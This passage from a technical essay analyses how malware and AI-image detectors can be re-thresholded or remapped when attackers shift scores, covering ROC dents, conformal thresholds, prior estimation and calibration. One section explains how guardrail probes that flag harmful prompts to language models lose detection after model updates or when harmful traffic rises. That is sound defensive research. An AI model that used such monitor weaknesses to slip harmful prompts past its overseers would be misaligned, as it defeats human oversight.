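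*Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) proves that a ROC curve built by ranking on the likelihood ratio is always concave, even if the ratio doesn't always increase with the score. In one of its examples, benign scores are spread evenly from 0 to 3, and malicious scores fall into the three unit intervals with probabilities of 1/18, 10/18 and 7/18. A score between 1 and 2 is therefore stronger evidence of malice than a score above 2. Flagging scores above 2 catches 39% of malicious cases with a false-positive rate of one third, while flagging scores between 1 and 2 catches 56% at the same false-positive rate.

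In both their longer paper and *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, Echauz and colleagues list three "previously unreported results": that a campaign dents the curve, that an operator can sometimes repair the dent, and that careless use of a detector for adversarial inputs damages the curve in ordinary traffic. The repair was not new. Flach and Wu had inverted unreliable score intervals fourteen years earlier, and Barreno and colleagues had shown how to do it optimally. Echauz and colleagues cite neither of these works, nor Sacchetto and Gasparini. The conclusion of the longer paper makes the narrower claim that the results are new "in the context of adversarial threats to deep neural networks". This is easier to defend, because none of the three earlier works explains how an attacker produces a dent, or proposes adding the repair when a campaign begins and removing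 it when the campaign ends.

### When only the malicious inputs change

Reversal works unusually well against the symmetrical campaign because attackers have corrupted both sides of the threshold. Many attackers only want to get malware past the detector. Echauz and colleagues also consider this case, with 62.5% of malicious inputs misjudged and benign inputs judged as usual. The log-odds at equal priors then become s − 0.909 when s is above 0 and s + 2.199 when s is below 0.

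The unchanged detector now has an operating point of (0.069, 0.375). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of benign inputs it passes, is 0.65. Lowering the threshold to −2.199 moves the operating point to (0.230, 0.905) and raises balanced accuracy to 0.837. The full reversal rule, which also stops flagging scores between 0 and 0.909, has an operating point of (0.195, 0.883) and a balanced accuracy of 0.844. The threshold shift alone achieves 97% of the possible improvement.

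A single threshold works so well because the shift does almost all its damage at scores below 0. Scores between −2.199 and 0 now contain 53% of malicious inputs and only 16% of benign ones, and lowering the threshold flags them all. The only remaining mistake that reversal could correct is flagging scores between 0 and 0.909, which contain 3.5% of benign inputs and 2.2% of malicious ones.

However, balanced accuracy does not show that this correction more than triples the false-positive rate, from 6.9% to 23%, which few operators would tolerate. If the operator must keep the rate at 6.9%, the best single threshold is still 0, and the detector catches 37.5% of malicious inputs, the same as with no correction. Choosing at random between thresholds of about 2.12 and −0.98 reaches the hull and catches 51%. Ranking inputs by the new log-odds catches 64%, because it stops flagging inputs that score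 between 0 and 2.16 and instead flags the more suspicious ones between −0.95 and 0. Whether a threshold shift is good enough therefore depends on the part of the curve where the operator has to work, and a summary measure such as balanced accuracy can be misleading.

The model also has the attackers' errors cluster just below the threshold, as natural errors do. In Echauz and colleagues' malware test, the detector misjudged altered files of both classes with high confidence, which pulled the whole curve down to around the chance line instead of forming a single dent in the middle. An operator facing such a campaign would have to look for intervals to reverse at the ends of the score range.

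### Reversal in ordinary traffic

In the model, a reversal rule does harm when there is no campaign. In ordinary traffic, 26% of inputs score between −2.597 and 2.597. The original detector classifies 76% of these correctly, so reversing its decisions makes 76% of them wrong. The operating point moves from (0.069, 0.931) to (0.205, 0.795), and accuracy falls from 0.93 to about 0.80. Echauz and colleagues print this accuracy as 0.79, but their formulas give 0.795. They call the effect "ROC inversion". In their test on ordinary images of handwritten digits, reversing the decisions for scores between −1.6 and 1.6 raised the false-positive rate almost tenfold.

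They use this result to argue against detectors of single adversarial inputs. Such a detector usually learns from equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary inputs. In that mixture, a score near 0 is good evidence that the main detector is wrong. In ordinary traffic, where errors are rare, the probability that the main detector is wrong does not exceed one half at any score, so overriding it cannot help on average.

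The argument is sound for the model, where the score is the whole input and the original detector is already optimal. But a real network discards information, so a second detector that uses other features of a file might correct some of its errors. Echauz and colleagues reply that if anyone could recognise error-inducing inputs accurately, developers would already have used that ability to improve training. That is a reasonable presumption about known attacks, but it doesn't prove that a second detector can never help.

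The same arithmetic shows how large a campaign must be before reversing decisions reduces errors. Let w be the share of each class that the original detector misjudges. The best rule reverses decisions for scores within a distance of 2.597 − ln[(1 − w)/w] from 0. This distance is 2.597 at w = 50% and zero at the ordinary error rate of 6.93%. If the operator keeps the full distance of 2.597 while the campaign fades, the correction becomes worse than the unchanged detector once w drops below 19%, which is still almost three times the ordinary error rate. The best distance at that point is only 1.16. An operator who removes the correction only after the attack is completely over will therefore have been causing extra errors for some time.

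### The prior changes the rule but not the curve

The calculations so far have assumed that half of all inputs are malicious. If a fraction π is malicious and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule flags an input when its log-likelihood ratio exceeds ln[(1 − π)/π]. In the symmetrical campaign, the ratio for scores below 0 is highest just below 0, at 2.597, and the ratio for scores above 0 is lowest just above 0, at −2.597. The best rule flags some scores below 0 while passing some above it only if ln[(1 − π)/π] lies between these two values, which means π is between 0.069 and 0.931. These limits are the detector's ordinary error rate and accuracy, because 2.597 is the natural log of accuracy divided by error rate.

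Outside this range, a single threshold is optimal even though the curve has a deep dent. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are malicious. The best threshold for ordinary traffic is 4.6, but keeping it during the campaign produces about 1,420 errors, compared with 1,000 if the detector flagged nothing. The best rule raises the threshold to 7.19, which catches only 15% of the malicious inputs but makes about 900 errors in total. The reversal rule for equal priors would catch 84% of them but raise about 15,600 false alarms.

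At a prior of 1%, the best rule reverses no decisions when costs are equal, but it reverses some if a missed malicious input costs more than 7.4 times as much as a false alarm, because the constant in the Bayes rule then falls below 13.43. For the campaign that only disguises malware, the best rule at equal costs reverses some decisions over a narrower range of priors, from about 10% to 71%.

Echauz and colleagues give the range from 0.069 to 0.931 but describe it as a property of the curve, writing that the curve has no dent to repair for priors outside that range. This cannot be right if the class-conditional score distributions stay fixed, because the prior then changes only the slope of the lines of equal cost and not the curve itself. At a prior of 1%, the highest such line touches the curve far to the left of the dent. The dent is still there and will matter again if the prior or the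 costs change.

### Reading a measured curve

An ROC curve drawn from real labels is a staircase, and Gneiting and Vogel note that such curves are rarely concave. Small dents appear by chance, so an operator should compare a dent's depth with the sampling error. In the symmetrical campaign, the bottom of the dent is 34 percentage points below the hull. With 100 labelled malicious inputs, the standard error of the true-positive rate there is 5 points, so the dent would be easy to tell from noise. The dent left by disguised malware alone is 13 points deep and could be hard to tell from noise with that many labels.

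Some dents are real but unrelated to an attack. Gneiting and Vogel point out that if both classes have normally distributed scores, the curve is concave only when the two standard deviations are equal. A small difference between them produces a slight hook at one end of the curve, usually too far from the operating point to matter.

An ROC curve can also drop without a dent, as in the earlier example where every malicious score falls by 4. The log-likelihood ratio becomes 0.75(s + 2), which still rises with the score, so no function of the score can rank inputs better than the score itself. At a prior of 1%, with both kinds of error weighted equally, the best threshold moves only from 4.6 to 4.1, and the detector catches 49% of the malware instead of the 80% it caught before the attack. The operator can get back to 80% by lowering the threshold to 0.6, but the false-positive rate then rises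 from 0.08% to 1.5%. Some covariate shifts also lower the curve without a dent, while leaving the probability of malice at each score unchanged.

The appropriate correction depends on how the new ROC curve compares with the old one and with its own convex hull near the point where the operator needs to work.

| Curve on recent labels | What has happened | Correction to try | What it can restore |
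|---|---|---|---|
| Same curve, with the operating point slid along it | The scores have moved but still rank inputs as before | Threshold shift | The old operating point, in full |
| Dented curve | The likelihood ratio no longer rises steadily with the score | Threshold shift if the best point lies away from the dent; otherwise score remapping that reverses some decisions | Part of the loss: in the symmetrical campaign, accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.67 with a threshold shift and to 0.84 with reversal |
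| Evenly lowered curve without a dent | The classes overlap more, but the score still ranks inputs as well as any function of it could | Threshold shift to the best point on the new curve | Only the best trade-off on the lower curve; anything more requires retraining or another source of information |

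## Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold requires choosing only one number. It doesn't change the ROC curve, so the result can be no better than the best operating point on the current curve. How well an operator can find that point depends on whether they have labelled inputs from both classes, only benign inputs, or only unlabelled scores.

### Labelled inputs from both classes

Yang and colleagues fit their constant to a small labelled sample of current images. They score the sample with the frozen detector and smooth the scores of each class by kernel density estimation. They then search for the threshold α that minimises the sum of the two error rates:

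R(α) = P(s > α | benign) + P(s ≤ α | positive)

Smoothing helps because the raw error count from a small sample changes in jumps, and many thresholds tie for the minimum. With 100 images, the search takes less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor. (In the expanded version of the formula that Yang and colleagues print, one sign is wrong. Taken literally, it is smallest when the detector flags everything.)

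R(α) gives the two error rates equal weight, which minimises errors only if the classes are equally common and both kinds of error cost the same. Otherwise, the operator should weight the rates as the Bayes rule does and minimise

(1 − π) · c_FP · P(s > α | benign) + π · c_FN · P(s ≤ α | positive)

The difference is large when malware is rare. If every malicious score in the example malware detector drops by 4, equal weights put the threshold at −2, midway between the two means. The detector then catches 93% of malware with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. With a prior of 1%, that means about 6,600 false alarms and 67 missed infections in 100,000 files. The correct weights put the threshold at 4.1, where the detector raises about 120 false alarms and misses about 510 infections.

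Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors of AI-generated images on two benchmarks, AIGCDetectBenchmark with 16 image generators and GenImage with eight. Each test set paired fakes from one generator with an equal number of real images, so equal weights were appropriate. They fitted the constant to 100 images drawn at random from each test set and averaged the results over ten runs. The correction raised the average accuracy of every detector on both benchmarks:

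| Detector and benchmark | Original threshold | Fitted with labels | Fitted without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, AIGCDetectBenchmark | 79.35% | 89.48% | 85.08% |
| AIDE, AIGCDetectBenchmark | 92.80% | 94.42% | 93.69% |
| RINE, GenImage | 81.78% | 97.94% | 97.59% |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 69.37% | 74.41% | 70.86% |

A constant is enough when a detector's scores already separate fake images from real ones. On fakes from the generator GLIDE in GenImage, the constant raised RINE's accuracy from 53.24% to 97.34%, so RINE had already ranked nearly all the fakes above the real images, and only its threshold was wrong. On fakes from DALL·E 2, the constant raised the accuracy of the older detector CNNSpot only from 51.25% to 51.70%, because its scores for real and fake images overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

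A third detector, FreDect, ranked some fakes below real images. Its accuracy on DALL·E 2 was 34.70% with the original threshold and 49.75% with the fitted one. A detector that flags every image, or none, gets 50% on a balanced test, so moving the threshold only raised FreDect to about chance. Reversing all its original decisions would have given 65.30%.

On fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, FreDect reached only 42.43% accuracy after correction, although a threshold above or below all the scores would have achieved 50%. Sampling error may be part of the reason. The search routine may also have contributed, since Yang and colleagues suggest Brent's method, which can stop at a local minimum. Checking a few hundred evenly spaced thresholds avoids that risk and takes almost no time.

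Yang and colleagues report that ten labelled images were often enough. This is plausible, because the total error changes slowly near its minimum. In the malware example, moving the threshold from −2 to −1 raises the average of the two error rates only from 6.7% to 7.3%. But a small sample cannot confirm a low false-positive rate. Even if the detector flags none of the about 50 real images in a sample of 100, the true false-positive rate could be almost 6%.

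These tests also favoured the method because each test set contained fakes from a single generator, so every generator got its own constant. An operator who receives fakes from many generators at once has to use one constant for all of them and should expect a smaller gain.

New generators caused the shift in these experiments, not an attacker trying to defeat a particular detector. The test closest to evasion used JPEG compression and blurring, which anyone can apply to an image. Moderate compression cut AIDE's accuracy on AIGCDetectBenchmark from 92.80% to 60.22%, and the correction raised it to 75.61%, recovering about half the loss. After heavy blurring, the detector LGrad performed at chance with or without the correction.

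Yang and colleagues also tested on Chameleon, a benchmark of about 11,000 fakes that people had mistaken for photographs and nearly 15,000 real photographs. Before correction, most of the detectors scored between 57% and 59%, about what a detector would score by classifying every image as real. The labelled correction raised CNNSpot's accuracy from 57.91% to 67.15%, but RINE's only from 58.54% to 58.83%. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to heavy overlap between the scores of real and fake images.

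### Benign inputs only

Many operators have plenty of inputs they know to be benign but few recent attacks. They can still set the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate. The operator scores n benign inputs with the current network, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses a high quantile as the threshold. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give an exact rule for a target rate of α:

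k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and flag an input when its score exceeds the k-th lowest benign score

The brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 benign scores and a target of 1%, k is 991, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

The rule works because the next benign input's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the stored scores, provided the input comes from the same source as the stored ones. The detector flags it only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places, which has a probability of at most α (10/1,001 in the example). If n is too small, k is greater than n and the rule sets an infinite threshold, which flags nothing. A finite threshold requires at least 99 benign scores for a target of 1% and at least 999 for a target of 0.1%.

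Shire and Kim applied nearly the same rule to their guardrail probes after language-model updates. They scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Across nine cases, the average false-positive rate on other benign prompts was between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. With fresh benign prompts instead of stored ones, the range was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target.

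Resetting the threshold this way can leave detection lower than it was before the model update. The largest rise in false positives followed the update to Mistral-7B. Before that update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. Afterwards, it caught 79.1% with the old threshold, but only because it flagged far more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to its intended level and reduced detection to 35.1%. On a second dataset, the same update and reset lowered detection from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

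The method does nothing against an attacker who changes only malicious inputs, because the benign scores and the threshold fitted to them stay the same.

### How many benign inputs are enough

Yun and colleagues' rule guarantees the false-positive rate only on average over the benign samples an operator might draw. A threshold fitted to one sample can give a higher or lower rate. For continuous scores, the actual false-positive rate of a fitted threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The table shows the range that contains the actual rate for 95% of samples.

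| Benign scores | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 2,500 | 4.2% to 5.9% | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| 5,000 | 4.4% to 5.6% | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Shire and Kim's ratios of 0.98 to 1.02 are therefore less reassuring than they look, because each is an average over 1,000 random splits of the same prompts into a part that sets the threshold and a part that tests it. An operator sets the threshold only once, and with 1,000 prompts the true rate could easily be half or one and a half times the target.

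How precisely an operator can set the false-positive rate depends mainly on how many benign scores lie above the threshold. With n benign inputs and a target rate of α, the typical relative error is about 1/√(nα), so a 20% error requires about 25 benign scores above the threshold. That takes 2,500 benign inputs at a target of 1%, and about 31,000 at 0.08%, the false-positive rate of the example malware detector.

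With 1,000 scores and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the ordinary rule gives a true rate above the target nearly half the time. An operator who has to stay below the target can choose a higher threshold. Flagging only scores above the fifth-highest keeps the true rate under 1% for about 97% of such samples. This lowers the average false-positive rate to 0.5%, but the detection rate is also lower than it would be at 1%.

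Yun and colleagues tested their rule on a detector that uses inconsistencies between a network's layers to identify adversarial images. They set the threshold from 5,000 benign scores, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and measured a rate of 5.58% on another 5,000 benign images. Sampling error alone could produce that difference. They also found that thresholds varied less when computed from larger subsets of the benign scores.

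More data does not help if it comes from the wrong source. When Yun and colleagues severely altered the benign images, the old threshold flagged too many of them. Refitting it on benign images from the new source brought the share flagged back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in five tests. If the benign traffic has changed, a few hundred recent inputs can be more useful than thousands of old ones, provided nobody has planted malicious inputs among them.

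### Unlabelled scores

An operator without labels might hope to find the threshold from the shape of the score distribution. Yang and colleagues reason that scores from two well-separated classes form two peaks, and that a good threshold lies near the valley between them. Their criterion treats the threshold as a balance point. They choose the α for which

∫ (s − α) · p(s) ds = 0

where p(s) is the smoothed distribution of all the scores. Because p(s) integrates to 1, the solution is α = ∫ s · p(s) ds, the mean score. Yang and colleagues state this in their appendix. The smoothing makes no difference to the result, since placing a symmetrical bell curve at each score leaves the mean unchanged. The whole procedure therefore amounts to averaging the unlabelled scores and using the average as the threshold.

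The mean score is π · m₁ + (1 − π) · m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores of the positive and benign classes. When the classes are equally common, this is the midpoint between the two means, which is the best threshold if both kinds of error are equally bad and the two distributions have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape. When one class is rarer, the mean moves towards the more common class, but the Bayes threshold moves the other way, because flagging a file requires stronger evidence when malware is rarer. The original example malware detector, before any attack, illustrates the gap between the two thresholds.

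| Prior | Best threshold for equal costs | Mean score | False-positive rate at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 40% | 0.4 | −1.6 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 1.4 | −4.8 | 21% |
| 1% | 4.6 | −7.8 | 48% |

At a prior of 1%, the method would flag almost half of all benign files, even though nothing had been wrong with the detector. Looking for the valley directly would not help either, because there are too few malicious scores to form a separate peak, so the combined distribution has no valley.

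On the two balanced image benchmarks, the mean often did nearly as well as the labelled method, for example with RINE. It raised each of the nine detectors' average accuracy on both benchmarks, by 0.9 to 15.8 percentage points. But it lowered accuracy on some generators. CNNSpot's accuracy on fakes from BigGAN in GenImage fell from 49.98% to 38.07%, and FreDect's on fakes from VQDM from 49.87% to 34.86%.

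These test sets were balanced, so the prior did not cause the losses. On a balanced test, accuracy below 50% means that the detector flags a larger share of real images than of fakes. For CNNSpot on BigGAN, the gap at the new threshold was 24 percentage points. Real images tended to score as more likely fake than the fakes did, but this probably didn't show at the original threshold because nearly all images of both kinds fell on the same side of it. It showed once the threshold moved into the middle of the scores. The threshold fitted with labels kept accuracy at 49.08%, but an operator without labels cannot tell which of two overlapping groups is the fakes.

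Evasion can make the method produce a poor threshold even when the classes are balanced and the classifier originally ranked files well. If half the malware in the example moves to around −6, the mean malicious score drops from 8 to 1, and the mean of all scores drops from 0 to −3.5. Moving the threshold from 0 to −3.5 raises the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 13%, but raises the detection rate only from 49% to 50%, because nearly all the evasive files still score below the threshold.

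#### Quantile transfer

In quantile transfer, the operator measures what share of unlabelled traffic scored above the detector's threshold before a change, then sets a new threshold that flags the same share afterwards. Shire and Kim tried this on their updated models with 1,000 prompts, of which 1% were harmful. The false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target, as long as the share of harmful prompts stayed the same.

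When the share of harmful prompts in traffic was raised from 1% to 5% after the update, the false-positive rate dropped to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target. The detection rate fell to between 20.5% and 22.9% on one dataset and about 32% on the other. When harmful prompts made up 25% of traffic, the probes detected no more than 7% of them on either dataset.

Quantile transfer fails when attacks become more common because it keeps the flagged share of traffic fixed, which raises the threshold. A probe that flags 1% of benign prompts and 40% of harmful ones flags about 1.4% of traffic when 1% of prompts are harmful. If harmful prompts rise to 5% of traffic and the flagged share stays at 1.4%, the probe can catch at most 28% of them, even if every flag is correct. If they rise to 25%, it can catch at most 5.6%.

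Shire and Kim saw a related failure when they used live traffic to re-estimate the averages and spreads used to standardise a probe's inputs. They had trained the probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, but the traffic was 99% benign, and the false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target. This method changes the probe's inputs rather than its outputs, but it fails for the same reason, a wrong assumption about the mix of classes. They also cite a concurrent paper on probes that predict a model's errors, which shows that no adjustment computed only from unlabelled scores can be calibrated for every update.

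### A changed prior

Unlabelled scores are more useful when the operator knows that only the prior has changed, because older labelled data then still describe the scores of each class. If a calibrated detector's score is the log-odds of malice at the old prior π₀, the log-odds at the new prior π₁ are

s + ln[π₁/(1 − π₁)] − ln[π₀/(1 − π₀)]

The correction is a constant, so a threshold shift is all the operator needs. What remains is to estimate π₁.

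One method uses the confusion matrix, the table of how often the detector flags and passes inputs of each class. The operator measures the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) on older labelled data. In new traffic, the detector flags a share a = π₁ · TPR + (1 − π₁) · FPR. Solving for the prior gives

π₁ = (a − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This is the two-class form of Black Box Shift Learning, which Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018. Their version handles any number of classes by inverting the whole confusion matrix, and retrains the classifier with the estimated class weights. An operator who only wants to move a threshold can skip the retraining. The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities to estimate the prior, but sampling errors in *a* distort the estimate more when the two rates are close together, because the formula divides by their difference.

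Saerens and colleagues had proposed another method in 2002, based on expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two estimates until they agree. It starts with q, the estimate of the new prior, equal to the old prior. It then repeats two steps, in which p is the detector's original calibrated probability for an input:

1. Update each input's probability of being malicious to (q/π₀) · p / [(q/π₀) · p + ((1 − q)/(1 − π₀)) · (1 − p)].
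2. Set q to the average of the updated probabilities.

Suppose a detector gives every file a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, calibrated for traffic that is half malicious. In new traffic, 26% of files get 0.9. The average probability is 0.31, which becomes the first new estimate of the prior. Updating every file's probability with that prior and averaging again gives 0.24. Repeating the process gives 0.22, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.20. The confusion-matrix formula gives the same answer in one step: (0.26 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.20. With finer-grained scores, expectation-maximisation can use more information than the share of files flagged.

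This adjustment needs calibrated probabilities, which modern neural networks often don't produce. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, therefore calibrate the outputs on held-out labelled data first. Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method, divides every logit by the same number. They found that this often left the average probability for a class too high or too low, so they also added a separate constant to each class's logit. With two classes, their method is the same as Platt scaling, which replaces the score s with A·s + B and fits A and B to the held-out data.

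They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a large change in class shares and 8,000 images, expectation-maximisation on uncalibrated outputs had a median squared error of 0.00795 in its estimated class weights. Temperature scaling reduced the error only to 0.00693, but adding the constants reduced it to 0.00022. The probability-based version of Black Box Shift Learning had an error of about 0.001 with or without calibration.

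Alexandari and colleagues also proved that the likelihood the procedure maximises is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a local maximum. They set π₀ to the detector's average calibrated probability on the held-out data, instead of the share of held-out labels that are positive. If they had used the label share, biased probabilities would make the procedure estimate a changed prior even when nothing has changed.

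Correcting for the estimated prior also improved the classifier's decisions. On photographs of retinas, where the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%, the correction raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points without calibration and 3.7 points with it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a regularised relative of Black Box Shift Learning did slightly better than expectation-maximisation when the shift was mild and data were plentiful. In all these experiments, the researchers created the shift by resampling images, which kept the class-conditional distributions fixed, but a real adversary may change those distributions too.

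### How evasion biases the estimated prior

Suppose that 30% of files are malicious and that a detector catches 90% of them, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Attackers then disguise their files so that the detection rate falls to 40%, but the share of malicious files stays at 30%. The detector now flags 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 15.5% of all files. The operator, still assuming a detection rate of 90%, estimates the prior as

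(0.155 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.12

The estimate has dropped from 0.30 to 0.12 although the true prior has not changed. The confusion-matrix method's estimate equals the true prior multiplied by (new TPR − FPR)/(old TPR − FPR), here 0.35/0.85. If evasion lowers the TPR to the FPR, the estimate is zero, however much malware is arriving. Expectation-maximisation also assumes fixed class-conditional distributions, and it gives the same 0.12 if the detector has only two possible outputs.

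The correction then makes the damage worse. A fall in the prior from 0.30 to 0.12 raises the threshold on a calibrated score by 1.1. Suppose both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and evasion lowers every malicious score by the same amount. Raising the threshold then cuts the detection rate from 40% to 26%. Among 10,000 files, the detector misses about 410 more malicious ones and raises about 200 fewer false alarms. With the same prior and costs, the best threshold after the attack is about 1.7 lower than the original. It would catch 62% of the malware, with a false-positive rate of 14%.

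A change in benign traffic causes the opposite error. Suppose the operator of the example malware detector estimates a prior of 1% using a threshold of 0, and a new office program then raises the detector's false-positive rate from 2.3% to 3.3%. The estimated prior doubles to about 2%. The operator lowers the threshold in response, although the amount of malware has not changed, and the new program sets off still more false alarms.

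An operator can partly check the assumption that only the prior has changed without using labels. If it holds, the live score distribution must be a mixture of the two stored class-conditional distributions. In the example, the narrow cluster of evasive files around −6 would make the live distribution fit any such mixture poorly, provided the cluster was large enough to stand out. But if the evasive files' scores were spread like those of ordinary benign files, the live distribution would still fit perfectly, so the check would not detect them and the estimate would count them as benign.

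A small labelled sample is a stronger check. If 30% of files are malicious, a random sample of 100 should contain about 30 malicious ones, with a standard error of less than 5. An estimated prior of 0.12 would be almost four standard errors too low. From the same 30 files, the operator would see that the detection rate had fallen far below 90% and would know to fit the threshold to labelled data instead of adjusting it for a new prior.

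## Remapping scores so that some decisions reverse

When half the malware in the example detector moves to scores around −6, a threshold low enough to catch it also flags every benign file that scores higher. A score remapping can flag the band around −6 and still pass the benign files just above it. This requires estimating the probability that a file is malicious at every score, which takes more labelled data than choosing a single threshold.

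### Fitting the new function

Echauz and colleagues build the remapping from recent labelled scores and leave the network as it is. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the scores of files from the campaign period that analysts or a reputation service have labelled, including ordinary files as well as altered ones.
2. Estimate each class's score density by kernel density estimation: p̂(s|y) = (1/n_y) Σ (1/h_y) φ((s − s_i)/h_y). Here y is the class, n_y is its number of scores, φ is the standard normal density and h_y, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bell curves.
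3. Combine the two densities by Bayes' rule, treating the classes as equally common: q(s) = p̂(s|1)/[p̂(s|1) + p̂(s|0)].
4. Send q to the machines that run the detector, for example as a table of values at closely spaced scores.
5. On each machine, look up q for every new score and flag the file if q exceeds a chosen threshold.

The same table works for any prior and any costs, even though step 3 treats the classes as equally common. The operator accounts for them by setting the threshold for q to C/(1 + C), where C is the constant in the Bayes rule, [(1 − π)/π] · [c_FP/c_FN]. This threshold is 0.5 for equal priors and costs, and 0.99 for a prior of 1% and equal costs.

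With exact densities, equal priors and equal weight on both kinds of error, the example detector's rule would flag scores between −7.2 and −4.5 and scores above 0.7.

| Rule, with half the malware around −6 | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged threshold of 0 | 2.3% | 49% | 27% |
| Best single threshold, −7.2 | 42% | 94% | 24% |
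| Remapped scores | 24% | 89% | 18% |

At a prior of 1%, the same function reverses nothing, because q reaches only about 0.7 at −6 and the threshold is 0.99.

### Bandwidth, sparse tails and false crossings

A reversal begins or ends where q crosses the threshold, so its position depends on how well the operator has estimated two densities. If the bandwidth is too small, the estimates have a spike at every labelled file, and q crosses the threshold many times by chance. If the bandwidth is too large, the estimates don't separate a narrow cluster of evasive files from the files around it.

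Echauz and colleagues used Silverman's rule to choose their bandwidths for malware. A common version sets the bandwidth to 0.9 × min(standard deviation, interquartile range / 1.34) × n^(−1/5), where n is the number of scores. The rule suits a single bell-shaped distribution, but a campaign can split the malicious scores into two groups far apart. With 200 files of each class in the example, the rule gives a bandwidth of 2.4 for malware. The estimated likelihood ratio at −6 is then about 0.9 instead of 2.3, so the decision there no longer reverses. With a bandwidth of 0.5 for both classes, the ratio would be about 2.0. It is safer to try several bandwidths and keep the one that gives the highest likelihood to scores left out of the estimate.

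The density ratio also has sampling error. A density estimate is about as precise as a count of the files in a window 3.5 bandwidths wide. With a bandwidth of 0.5, that window contains about 30 of the 200 benign files and 60 of the malicious ones, so the ratio of 2.0 has a standard error of about 0.4. That is precise enough to justify a reversal at equal priors and costs, where the ratio only has to exceed 1.

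When malware is rare, the main constraint is the number of labelled benign files. If 1% of files are malware, flagging a score interval that contains half the malware reduces errors only if the interval contains less than about 0.5% of benign files. To be 95% confident of this, the operator needs about 600 labelled benign files, even if none of them fall in the interval.

Beyond the lowest and highest labelled scores, the shape of the bell curves determines q. Echauz and colleagues used bandwidths of 0.687 for benign files and 0.928 for malware. The wider malware curves fade more slowly, so the function classifies every file as malicious once its score is far enough from the data in either direction. For example, if the lowest malicious score is 1 above the lowest benign one, q rises above one half again about 3 below the lowest benign score. A very low score, which the original detector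 treats as strong evidence that a file is benign, would then trigger an alarm. Equal bandwidths do not solve the problem, because files far beyond the data are then assigned to whichever class has the most extreme labelled score in that direction. It is safer to keep the original decision wherever there are few labelled files.

An operator can check a proposed reversal on new labelled files from the same score interval. Suppose malicious and benign files are equally common overall and both kinds of error are equally serious. If the two classes were also equally common within the interval, 20 or more of 30 such files would be malicious only about 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that result. The operator cannot reuse the files that were used to find the interval, because the interval was chosen to fit them.

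### Why most calibrators cannot reverse a decision

Standard calibration tools also turn scores into probabilities, but many of them preserve the order of the scores. Temperature scaling does not even change which scores are above 0. Platt scaling uses A·s + B, which has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold if A is positive, but reverses the whole ranking, including the parts that were right, if A is negative.

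Platt scaling fitted to the symmetrical campaign in the one-dimensional model has a positive A, because high scores far from the threshold still indicate malice, and a B of 0, by symmetry. Every decision at a threshold of one half therefore stays the same, and accuracy stays at 50%, while reversal would raise it to 84%. Isotonic regression, which the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes, can only merge the scores in a dent.

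Histogram binning divides the scores into intervals, called bins, and replaces each score with the share of files in its bin that are malicious. This share can rise or fall from one bin to the next, so binning can reverse the decisions in some bins and keep them in others.

Binning, which can reorder scores, is less accurate than Platt scaling when Platt scaling's simpler model is correct. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero compared the methods on simulated data where they knew the true probability at every score. They measured risk, the average squared difference between a method's output and that probability, over 100 random samples and reported the 90th percentile. When the true curve had the form that Platt scaling assumes, Platt scaling's risk was 0.00012 and binning's was 0.00084. When the curve had a different form, Platt scaling's risk rose to 0.0037,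 while binning's was 0.0008. The true probability never fell as the score rose in either simulation, so an order-preserving method can be inaccurate even when no decision needs reversing.

### How many bins to use

Uniform-mass binning sorts n labelled files by score and divides them into b bins of nearly equal size. Suppose the operator of the example detector has 1,000 labelled files from a campaign, 40% of them malicious, and uses ten bins. A bin centred on −6 would be about 0.75 wide, and about 60 of its 100 files would be malicious. The standard error of that 60% is 5 percentage points, so this is fair evidence for reversing the decision there. The outermost bins extend to the ends of the range, so an extreme score gets its bin's average, which avoids the erratic tails of a density estimate.

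More bins follow the true curve more closely but leave fewer files in each. Sun and colleagues split the risk into two parts that reflect this trade-off. The calibration part is the error in each bin's measured share, and the sharpness part is the information lost by treating all scores in a bin alike. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and enough data,

calibration part ≤ [√(ln(4b/δ)/(2(⌊n/b⌋ − 1))) + 1/⌊n/b⌋]²

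sharpness part ≤ 8K²/b²

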